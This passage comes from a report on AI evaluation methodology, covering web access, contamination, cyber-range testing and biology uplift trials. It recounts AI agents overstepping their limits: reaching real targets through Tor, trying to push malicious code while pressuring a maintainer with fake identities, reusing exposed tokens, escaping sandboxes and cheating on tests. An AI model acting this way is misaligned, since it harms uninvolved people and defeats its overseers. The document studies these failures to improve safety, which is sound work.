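CAISI counts helpful information as solution contamination only if it goes beyond what the testers intended and what would be available in the realistic setting. Testers can draw the same line here as the one suggested for supplied documents by asking whether a user with a new problem of the same kind could find a similar page. The owner of a real computer network does not publish a guide to breaking into it. Someone repairing a newly discovered software fault could not look up a fix that hasn't been written yet, but could find a manual, a research paper or a list of common programming errors.

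Some of what researchers count as contamination would pass this test. Wang and colleagues found that another search agent, Valyu, had a leakage rate of 78% on PubMedQA. PubMedQA takes its questions from articles in PubMed, a database of medical research. An agent that finds the source article has found what a doctor with the same question would look for. Finding the article spoils a test of whether the agent can reason without it, but not a test of whether the agent can find good medical evidence.

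Cybersecurity has harder cases, such as CVE-Bench, which asks agents to exploit software flaws that are already in a public catalogue. CAISI used to tell agents not to look up any information about the flaw beyond what they were given. It now lets them download and inspect the software's source code, because human researchers often do so, but still forbids them to look up detailed analyses of the flaw or code that exploits it.

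The ban on using published exploits makes sense if CAISI wants to know whether a model can write an exploit itself, since that skill would also apply to flaws nobody has written about. But a criminal attacking an unpatched server can use any published exploit. If the test is meant to measure what such a criminal could achieve with the model, finding and adapting published code is part of that ability, and an agent barred from doing so will score too low.

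If the criminal could find the code without the model, the agent's success would exaggerate the added danger. That is a good reason to add a comparison group with web access and no model, which would measure uplift directly. Taking away the model's web access would not help, because the result would then reflect neither what the criminal could already do nor what the criminal could do with the model.

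The server crashes on CVE-Bench raise a similar problem. CAISI is right to count them as failures on that task, because a crash doesn't show whether the model could exploit the specified flaw. But a real attacker may only want to take the server offline, so testers who want to assess potential harm should record crashes separately and examine how much skill they required.

### What each remedy takes away

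Testers can stop a model from finding answers in several ways. Most of them also take away something that a real user would have.

| Remedy | What a real user has and the model loses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No web access | Everything online | Answers in the test's own files |
| Blocking certain sites | Useful material on those sites | Copies on other sites |
| Allowing only certain sites | The rest of the web | Answers on the permitted sites |
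| A frozen copy of the web, or search limited by date | Newer research and tools | Answers from before the chosen date |
| New, unpublished tasks | Nothing | Leaks once the tasks are in use |
| Transcript review | Nothing during the test | Cheating that reviewers miss |

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes different web restrictions for different subjects. Coding tests run fully offline, while agents in cyber tests can install software packages and visit a list of approved sites. CAISI's transcripts had shown that agents often used the web legitimately, mostly to install packages, but also to read documentation and look up the factors of large numbers for cryptography puzzles. CAISI acknowledges that full access can be the most realistic way to measure a model's maximum ability. The safety margin for a restricted test must therefore include what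 a user could gain from the parts of the web that the test blocks.

A frozen copy of the web lets testers repeat a run and compare models fairly. Wang and colleagues recommend a shared, isolated collection for this reason. But the copy becomes less realistic as it ages, and choosing its date is difficult. Cybench, released in 2024, uses puzzles from competitions held between 2022 and 2024. A copy made the day before its release could still contain competitors' write-ups of the solutions. Testers would need to use a separate date for each puzzle or remove the write-ups one by one.

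New tasks avoid this trade-off because the model can use the whole web, as a real user could, without finding a published answer. But they are expensive to write, and outsiders cannot check them while they are secret. They also lose their value if an agent's searches or a careless upload reveals them. In July 2026, NIST adopted a version of this approach with an evaluation programme that keeps its test data from developers. The programme starts with models that interpret images in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Withholding the data is mainly meant to keep it out of training, but it also makes the answers harder to find during a test.

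Transcript review works with any of these arrangements. CAISI suggests discarding cheated attempts when they are rare, and having an automated judge mark them as failures when they are common. For a release decision, both options are risky because of the problem seen with Opus 4.8. Rerunning the task with the page involved blocked, and using that result, would be safer. Reviewers can also miss cheating in long transcripts. Kouremetis and colleagues found that their AI judge overlooked signs of cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, so they added an automatic search for suspicious commands and had a person settle the remaining disagreements.

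Other people need to know which remedy testers choose. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other testers ran it without, and it learned of the difference only by reading their transcripts. It therefore asks benchmark creators to specify which tools and what internet access a model should have, and asks testers to publish transcripts or at least their settings and review methods.

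NIST has been preparing broader guidance, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2). According to CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft was open for public comment until 31 March 2026, and adoption is voluntary. NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government testing bodies, refers evaluators to the draft for advice on designing scaffolds and configuring sandboxes, the isolated environments where agents work. CAISI has also continued to publish its methods on a research blog, including *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, a follow-up to its cheating review.

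Unpublished tasks and careful review would let testers give models web access without inflating the score. These measures would not make web access safe, because an agent can act on the internet as well as read it. AISI's *Incident Report* acknowledged this after agents in a July 2026 cyber test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

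## The UK institute's decision to take cyber tests offline

Until August 2026, AISI gave agents open internet access by default when it tested them on cyber ranges. It wanted to measure the most a model could do for an attacker, and real attackers use the internet to download hacking tools, read about known software flaws and rent servers. A test without these aids would need a larger safety margin.

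AISI also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous activity when the public uses a model. This serves the same purpose as testing a helpful-only model. Developers let AISI do this because they trust it as a testing partner. AISI described both choices as common practice in frontier testing. Agents also needed internet access to download tools for their tasks. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and it later acknowledged that it had not revisited that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

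### 122 runs in July 2026

In late July 2026, AISI compared an existing cyber range with a new one in 122 runs of seven models. The agents had to act as cybersecurity experts, break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag, according to OpenAI's (2026) account of the test.

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team found that some agents had acted against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

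| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 went out of scope in about one run in five, but this is a poor estimate of how often it would do so again because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents reused the accounts and files it had left behind. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub access token that another company's agent had left exposed.

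The clean record of the other five models is also weak evidence. They averaged about nine runs each, and a model that went out of scope in one run in five would still have a 13% chance of staying in scope for nine independent runs.

Material that agents share on the internet can also distort capability scores. The usual formula for measurement error assumes attempts are independent, but if one agent leaves help for the next, a later success partly depends on the earlier run. Cooperation is still worth measuring, because real attackers could have their agents work together. A tester can measure it by giving a group of agents a shared channel and counting the group as one attempt.

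The July test could not show how much internet access improved the models' results, because AISI enabled it throughout. Internet access may have added little on these tasks. NeuralTrust, a security company, notes that an agent could technically solve both ranges without the open internet. To measure the benefit, AISI would have had to run the same models on the same ranges without internet access.

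### What the agents knew about the rules

AISI says this happened partly because the agents kept looking for ways to finish a hard task, including ways their operators had not foreseen. In some runs, AISI had also misconfigured the prompt, so the task wrongly appeared impossible within the intended scope. AISI thinks models are more likely to break rules when a task looks nearly impossible, but this explains only part of the behaviour, because some agents did the same when they had the instructions they needed.

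The test also had no dedicated monitoring. The alert came from AISI's general security monitoring, three days after the out-of-scope activity began on 25 July. The law firm Pinsent Masons says AISI identified five possible factors in its technical report, including the disabled safeguards.

The misconfigured prompts also affect the capability results. If a model fails because its instructions made a task seem impossible, the failure is weak evidence that it lacks the ability. AISI has since added checks that each task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route.

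AISI and OpenAI describe the instructions differently. In its public account, AISI emphasises that it had not specifically told agents to avoid using the open internet for attacks or to avoid deceiving people. AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. OpenAI adds that AISI's prompt named the networks the agents could attack and listed several systems as out of scope. The two accounts are compatible, and OpenAI agrees that the agents had no explicit rules about how to use the internet. But a reader of AISI's post alone could easily conclude that the agents were given no limits at all.

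The boundary left most of the internet in neither category. OpenAI says AISI meant to authorise attacks on the simulated networks but no interaction with systems outside them. Taken literally, that would also have ruled out the downloads that AISI had enabled internet access for. The agents needed to know what they could do on an outside website, for example that they could download a program but not open an account or send a message.

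Clearer instructions would probably have helped, but AISI could not have relied on them. In Dreadnode's hacking tests, explicit warnings greatly reduced cheating but did not end it. Australian government guidance published in November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, also cautions against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends limiting an agent's permissions, using credentials that expire quickly, and practising an emergency shutdown.

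### Irregular's tests and the August debate

Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, had a similar problem in tests that were meant to be offline. OpenAI says Irregular told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access. The scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee reach sensitive data in a company's production database. Irregular had invented the fictional company's name, but it matched a real domain.

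Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the company normally checks invented names against real companies and websites, but missed this one because the domain was little known. The models had the internal addresses of the simulated target, and almost all of them stayed inside the simulation. A few instead exploited weaknesses in the real website and reached a production database. Irregular thinks this reveals little about any particular model's ability, because the site lacked common protections and most frontier models could easily have exploited it.

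Such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. This made them hard to detect, because the logs of a hacking test contain a lot of suspicious activity even when the test goes as planned. The rate is far below AISI's 10 in 122, but the tasks differed too much for a useful comparison.

Telling the models that they were offline may have made the mistake more dangerous, because it gave them good reason to treat every website they could reach as part of the simulation. Testers should confirm that the network is closed before telling a model it is offline, and keep checking, since someone can register a matching domain after the test is built.

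As the law firm Lowenstein has pointed out, the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents need different remedies. Testing offline would have prevented AISI's incident, but it would not have fixed Irregular's faulty configuration. OpenAI's agents were already in an isolated environment, which they escaped before breaking into Hugging Face.

By late August, AI companies and security firms were debating whether to connect more of their test environments to the internet. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) notes that this would reverse technology firms' generation-long practice of isolating dangerous software in sandboxes. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, argued that testers must get a model as close as possible to the threat they want to measure. The company says controlled internet access is sometimes critical for this.

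Lahav's argument is strongest when a developer wants to use a low score to justify a release, because an agent that fails offline may have lacked only a tool that anyone could download. But the owners of the websites and software projects that agents attacked had not agreed to take part in a test, and AISI acknowledged that in several cases the agents failed only because people were vigilant. Realistic tests become more informative and more dangerous as models become more capable, so a level of access that was reasonable for one generation of models may not be for the next.

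The number of known incidents may also understate the danger. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a research scientist at the security company SentinelOne, told Insurance Journal that there could be victims nobody has identified. Irregular's experience supports this concern, since a customer was the first to disclose its incident publicly.

Isolation also keeps published solutions out of reach and makes runs easier to repeat. But isolation can fail, and AISI has published research on how. In March 2026, AISI released SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether agents can break out of containers, a common way of isolating software. The following month, AISI reported that an agent inside a sandbox had identified AISI by name and worked out who one of its human operators was.

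### From open access to local resources

In August, AISI announced that staff would have to justify giving an agent internet access in a cyber range, where access had been the default. It planned to add to the ranges the detailed network controls it already used in its other evaluations, along with monitoring that could block an agent's actions during a test. It hoped to keep the tests as realistic as possible. In the meantime, it paused its highest-risk cyber tests.

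Under the stricter October policy, AISI no longer allows internet access during agentic cyber tests, in which a model acts over many steps, and keeps the resources the agents need on its own systems. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, published on 1 October 2026, announced that the institute had completed the first phase of its security work and could resume most testing. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cybersecurity agency, helped with the changes.

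An offline test can still be open-book. The model can use only what the testers store locally, and some of what an attacker gets from the internet is much easier to store than the rest.

| What an attacker gets online | What testers can supply locally | What the model still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tools and other software | Copies of the programs | Tools the testers did not think of |
| Manuals and research | Stored documents | Newer material |
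| Known flaws and published attack code | A copy of public databases | Flaws published since the copy |
| Servers, accounts and online services | Simulated services | Unexpected behaviour of real services |
| People to deceive or ask for help | Actors or simulated people | Real people's reactions |

For a task such as breaking into a network that no outsider uses, the items in the first three rows may supply almost everything that matters, so the margin for missing internet access could be small. The margin would have to be much larger for an attack that depends on deceiving employees, because an offline test would leave out much of what makes the attack work.

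If testers store only the five programs needed to solve the range, the agent no longer has to work out which tools to use. A large general collection, chosen before the test, would avoid this problem but would need regular updates.

AISI does not control all of the conditions. It needs developers' agreement to test models with their classifiers off, and OpenAI said in August that it would review how it assesses outside testers' requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says AISI wants to help establish shared practices for developing and overseeing frontier models but is not trying to impose requirements. Irregular is preparing a white paper on running cyber tests safely. Until testers agree on common conditions, a reader comparing results from two cyber ranges needs to check what network access the agents had in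 each.

### Restricted and simulated internet access

Testers can limit agents to selected websites, as CAISI does in its cyber tests, rather than giving them full internet access or none. This works well for installing software but requires care with sites that let users post. GitHub, for instance, is a source of tools, but it is also where AISI's agents contacted a real maintainer. Read-only access would still carry some risk, because an ordinary-looking page request can exploit a badly secured website.

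A safer version stores copies of the permitted sites on the testers' own computers. The agent can browse, search and download as if it were online, but its requests never reach the real sites. Testers can also build a simulated internet with working accounts, email and software repositories. If an agent tries to deceive someone or attack a company there, the testers can observe the attempt without involving an outsider. The drawback is the work needed to build enough of the internet for an agent to use it naturally.

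Language models can supply some of that realism cheaply. For *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, published on 28 September 2026, AISI used Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the whole test, including the results of the agent's actions. AISI kept GPT-6 Astra's cyber classifiers off to see what the model would attempt. In these simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did, and no action reached a real system.

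This method is better for studying how a model tends to behave than for measuring its capabilities. When an agent attacks a simulated server, another language model determines whether the attack works. It might accept an attack that would fail against real software, or reject one that would succeed. A capability test needs real software inside the closed network, with simulation limited to things such as employees' replies.

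Even the evidence about a model's choices is open to dispute, because the model may realise it is being tested. After the July incident, newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests by Anthropic and AISI. The two organisations disagreed about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The same doubt affects capability scores only if a model that recognises a test tries harder or less hard than it would for a real user.

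### The December result on a hardened range

AISI's next major cyber result shows how much a test can establish without reproducing an attacker's whole situation. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then consulted the NCSC on a series of harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in.

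On 1 December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models had solved the range in every completed run, with no human help and with their cyber safeguards off. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI included for comparison, never succeeded.

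The result came two months after AISI took its agentic cyber tests offline, so the agents presumably had no internet access. That would not weaken the main finding. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that completing a task establishes a lower bound on a system's capability. An attacker with internet access could do at least as much with the same model. Under the clearance rule, once M has reached the threshold T, the model fails whatever the developer adds for later gains or missing aids.

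Luck is also an unlikely explanation for 12 successes in 12 runs. If the runs were independent, a model would need a true success rate of at least 78% to have even a 5% chance of solving all 12. But that figure applies only to this network under these conditions, two of which made the task easier than a real attack. Nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the agents more access at the start than AISI had intended.

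These advantages limit what the result establishes as a lower bound. It shows that the models could compromise Zero Energy from the position they were given, with no one trying to stop them, but not that they could do so from the intended starting point or against an alert security team. A safety margin cannot correct for this, because it allows for scores that are too low, and here the error may have made the score too high. AISI would need to repeat the runs with the correct starting access.

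The extra access probably does not explain the whole result. If GPT-5.6 Sol also started with it, the error alone was not enough to make the range easy. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra also did original security research to get in. AISI had not built in a route, so the models could not have found an intended solution online or remembered one from training.

The attacks were also cheap, with a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the time the model needed as five hours. The next day, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reported that the NCSC had not waited for a more realistic test before urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

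GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is harder to interpret. With internet access, it might have found a useful tool or a description of a similar flaw. AISI's research on test-time compute suggests that a larger token budget might also have helped. The model's score of zero is therefore weak evidence that an attacker could not use it to compromise such a network. To use the result in an inability argument, a developer would need to know which resources AISI had stored locally and add a margin for the useful ones that were missing.

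GPT-6.2 Astra scored 12 out of 12 on Zero Energy, so retesting it there with internet access could not show a higher success rate. Testers could still compare the time and cost of each attack, but they would need a harder range, preferably one with active defenders, to find the limit of the model's abilities.

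## Biology trials in which every participant has the internet

An agent can attack a simulated network by itself, so AISI could measure GPT-6.2 Astra without recruiting people. In biology, a person usually has to turn advice into laboratory work, and that person already has the web. Testers therefore run trials in which everyone may use the internet and a randomly chosen group may also use a model. They measure the model's uplift by comparing that group's results with those of the control group, which doesn't have the model.

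Testing the model alone measures its knowledge, which may have little to do with uplift. A model that answers every virology question correctly adds little if a user could find the same answers in an afternoon of searching. It also adds little if the user asks the wrong questions or cannot recognise a bad answer. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that existing biology tests provide only limited evidence about the danger. Sceptics think the physical work is the main obstacle, and testing that claim probably requires studies with people in laboratories.

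Adding a control group also means that withholding something useful can make the measured uplift either too low or too high. It is too low if testers withhold it from the people with the model, in which case the safety margin has to make up the difference, and too high if they withhold it from the control group.

### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) describes an early trial of this kind. The 100 participants were 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone completed five written research tasks covering the stages of creating a biological threat. Specialists graded the answers without knowing who had used the model.

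On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the experts' average by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. With about 25 people in each of the four groups, the study could detect only very large effects, so it could not rule out smaller ones. OpenAI described the result as "at most a mild uplift".

The experts seem to have gained more than three times as much as the students, but refusals may account for some of the gap, because OpenAI gave the experts a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse. The model also had no browsing or data-analysis tools, which OpenAI thought could have made it noticeably more useful. A safety margin based on this study would have to cover the missing tools and, for the students, the refusals.

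OpenAI did not know how large a gain would be worrying, and that difficulty remains even though GPT-4 is long out of date. OpenAI tried counting the people who scored at least 8 out of 10. More people reached that score with the model than without it on almost every task, but those differences weren't significant either.

### The uplift ratio for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic has since given numbers for the results it would find worrying. Its system card for Claude Opus 4, the report published with the model in May 2025, describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. The other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed, and could use its extended reasoning and research tools. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

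| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic considered an uplift ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable and thought a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. The gap between the two thresholds works as a safety margin. If a model measured exactly 2.8, better tools or more skilful users could multiply the uplift by about 1.8 before it reached 5.

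Opus 4 scored below the lower line, but Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out the need for stronger safeguards, so it applied them. That caution was justified because the groups were small. If each group had nine people and the ± figures describe how much individuals varied, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from roughly 1.8 to 3.6, and the 2.8 line is well inside it. However, every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure, and Anthropic regards written plans as much weaker evidence than real-world attempts.

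No model could have reached the upper line, a ratio of 5, in this trial. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4. Anthropic offered a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative. If that means the difference between the two groups' scores, it was also impossible, since the largest possible difference was 0.75. Only the 2.8 line could have affected the decision.

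### How a better control group lowers the ratio

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend the ratio as the main measure of uplift. They write it as

U = HAI / H,

where HAI is the performance of people with the model and H is the performance of people without it. The ratio is easy to understand and has no units, so it allows comparisons between different kinds of task. But it is very sensitive to H. The first row below uses Anthropic's scores for Opus 4, and the other rows are invented.

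| Case | Internet only | Internet and model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trial | 25 | 63 | 38 | 2.5 |
| Both groups score 10 points more | 35 | 73 | 38 | 2.1 |
| Only the control group scores 10 points more | 35 | 63 | 28 | 1.8 |
| The control group scores 5 points less | 20 | 63 | 43 | 3.2 |

In the second case, people with the model write better plans than they did in Anthropic's trial, yet the ratio falls. In the last case, a slightly weaker control group pushes the same model's ratio past 2.8. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat this as a sign that the model has given people a new ability, but in a small trial of a hard task it could easily happen by chance.

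Claude Opus 4.5 came very close to a threshold of this kind. Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training to write a protocol for reconstructing a virus, and registered in advance that a ratio above 2 between the scores of the group with the model and the control group would be an important signal. The model's system card reports a ratio of 1.97. The group with the model scored 66.8%, so the ratio would have reached 2 if the control group had scored about half a percentage point lower.

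Participants in this trial had four days, compared with two in the equivalent trial of Opus 4. Anthropic notes that the control group did better with the extra time, and the published ratios imply that its score rose from about 27% to 34%. Anthropic was right to compare each model with its own control group, but giving everyone more time can reduce the ratio even when the people with the model also produce better work.

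For Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic judged the virus-protocol trial by a different measure, the number of critical failures out of a possible 18. This count doesn't depend on the control group, but Anthropic also changed the threshold. In the Opus 4.5 trial, an average below 4.5 failures would have been an important signal, while for Mythos Preview only an average below 1.8 counted as notable. People using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, which would have met the earlier threshold.

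Anthropic had called the old threshold highly conservative and warned that it might change. Regardless of the new threshold, Anthropic applied its safeguards against known biological weapons to Mythos Preview. But a reader comparing two system cards that each report a model below the threshold needs to check that both used the same one.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Before 2026, the published trials in real laboratories were very small. In 2024, Anthropic ran a pilot with eight people, described in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). It found no uplift, but even the participants with only the internet did well, which left little room for a model to help. A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), recruited employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory and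 compared an AI reasoning model with the internet alone.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial by the research organisation Active Site. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with minimal laboratory experience into 76 who had the internet alone and 77 who also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They received objectives and safety training but no scientific instructions for the five tasks, which together modelled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers assessed the results without knowing which group each person was in.

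The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore could not rule out that models greatly reduced people's chance of success, or that they raised it from 6.6% to about 17%.

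Hong and colleagues had planned for far more successes, assuming completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had expected 12% without models and 27% with them. Unlike Anthropic's pilot, which had been too easy to reveal much, this trial was too hard. At the control group's actual completion rate, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

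A developer could misuse the phrase "no significant difference" to argue that a model adds no danger. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test instead, which checks whether the data rule out every effect larger than a limit chosen beforehand. This trial's interval would rule out a ratio of 2.8 but not a ratio of 2. Anthropic's figure of 2.8 also can't be applied directly to this trial, because it applied to scores for written plans, while Hong and colleagues counted people who finished laboratory work. Active Site says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result gives some confidence that there was no large effect.

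The secondary results mostly favoured the group with models. In cell culture, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). People with models finished the cell culture task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

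Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and they examined many outcomes, so no single favourable figure is strong evidence. Still, the results consistently favoured the use of models, which makes a modest benefit more likely than none. Progress through individual steps also matters for a safety margin, because someone who gets further in eight weeks may finish in twelve.

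Success in the trial was in some ways easier than it would be for a real attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials, and never had to combine the tasks into one project. The uplift ratio from such a trial also does not measure the increase in real-world risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, forecasters estimated that if a future repeat found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely.

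### Search engines with AI answers

"Internet only" is becoming harder to define because ordinary search engines now show answers written by language models. Hong and colleagues blocked these answers for the control group, along with every AI service they knew of. Only 4 of the 76 people in that group reported using AI tools, and excluding those four people did not change any conclusion.

Blocking AI answers makes the control group less like today's internet users. If a new model is only slightly better than the AI anyone can already use, most of the measured uplift would exist even if the developer never released the model. A developer could reasonably object to being held responsible for all of that uplift.

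If the web baseline includes answers from earlier AI models, a policy with a fixed threshold can miss a large cumulative gain in capability. Suppose the threshold is 2.8 and each new model gives an uplift of 1.5 over a web that includes the previous model's answers. After three such models, people would be about 3.4 times as capable as they were at the start (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5), even though the uplift in each trial was well below the threshold.

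Anthropic avoids this by measuring uplift against what people could achieve with the tools available in 2023. That baseline is fixed, but recreating it becomes more artificial each year, and blocking AI services does not remove web pages that people have since written with a model's help. A trial with three groups would answer both questions. The first group would have the web without AI, the second would also have the AI tools already on the market, and the third would have the new model as well. Comparing the third group with the first would show whether the total uplift had become dangerous, and comparing it with the second would show how much of that uplift the new model had added.

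### Novices who get little from a model

A trial with people measures what the participants get from a model, which may be far less than the model could provide. Everyone in the Active Site trial had four hours of training in using language models. Yet 40% of the participants with model access never uploaded an image, which might have helped a model identify what was going wrong. Their total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

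The trial was a fair test of novices in the summer of 2025, who would have used a model as badly as the participants did. But people become more skilful at using models, and others build easier tools on top of the same model, so a developer who relies on the result needs a safety margin for both. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable as an estimate of the worst case.

The benefit of more practice is also unclear. People who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a substantial benefit.

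Bad advice was a problem too. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a study for SecureBio and the research institute RAND, reanalysed the participants' conversations and notebooks. It focused on one task that began with choosing materials and a method, which participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 participants with access to models as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them completed the task, so the hands-on work looked like the main obstacle.

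According to the notebooks, many of the 56 participants requested both right and wrong materials, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right materials and a suitable method in their last attempt. The 12 successes were therefore 41% of the participants who had a chance of succeeding, rather than 21% of all 56.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. If all 60 people who began the task had chosen correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. This rough estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. It still suggests that better models could increase uplift even if their users are no more skilled.

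Testers can estimate how much people hold a model back by also testing the model alone, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. Anthropic did this in its four-group Mythos Preview trial.

| Group | Number | Average critical failures (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 6 people | Not given here |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 6.6 |
| Internet and Claude Mythos Preview | 12 people | 4.3 |
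| Claude Mythos Preview as an agent | 5 runs | 4.0 |

Biologists with PhD-level training who used Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the control group. The agent did about as well as these biologists, so their expertise added little on this written task. Anthropic can reasonably estimate the quality of the model's written work from agent runs alone, but an agent running on a computer cannot show whether a novice could carry out the protocol.

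### Results that arrive after the next model

The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published it the following February. Participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five days, so the results mostly describe older models. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, counts four new frontier models released during the trial. In a post for METR (2026), he notes that developers usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

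Anthropic's shorter trials have the same difficulty. Because trials with people take longer than automated tests, Anthropic tested an earlier snapshot of Mythos Preview and relied on the automated scores to argue that the released version was comparable. For Sonnet 4, it acknowledged that the trial snapshot was probably less capable than the final model.

Righetti proposes running large trials about every six months and using them to check the cheaper tests that developers run on each model between trials. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, but most of that was a fixed cost, so adding another model would cost little. He thinks finding skilled staff is the harder part, since the trial needed four people's full attention for more than a year.

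Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a statistical version of the same idea, in which researchers use past trials to estimate how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then predict a new model's uplift from its scores. This would need many more trials than exist. Benchmark results had led experts to expect far more uplift from the mid-2025 models than Hong and colleagues found, and a formula fitted to those models could underestimate the uplift from newer ones that give better advice.

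Righetti limits his proposal to releases that a developer can at least partly reverse. If a trial finds dangerous uplift three months after release, a company that runs the model on its own servers can still strengthen the safeguards. A company that has published the weights cannot, so it would need either a trial of the final model before release or a safety margin large enough to cover what a later trial might find.

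## How much models gain after they are tested

A developer who relies on a safety margin needs to estimate g, the gain expected after the test. Researchers have tried to estimate it as a multiple of training computation, as points on a test, and as a yearly rate. Most of their data come from models now several generations old.

### Gains measured in training compute

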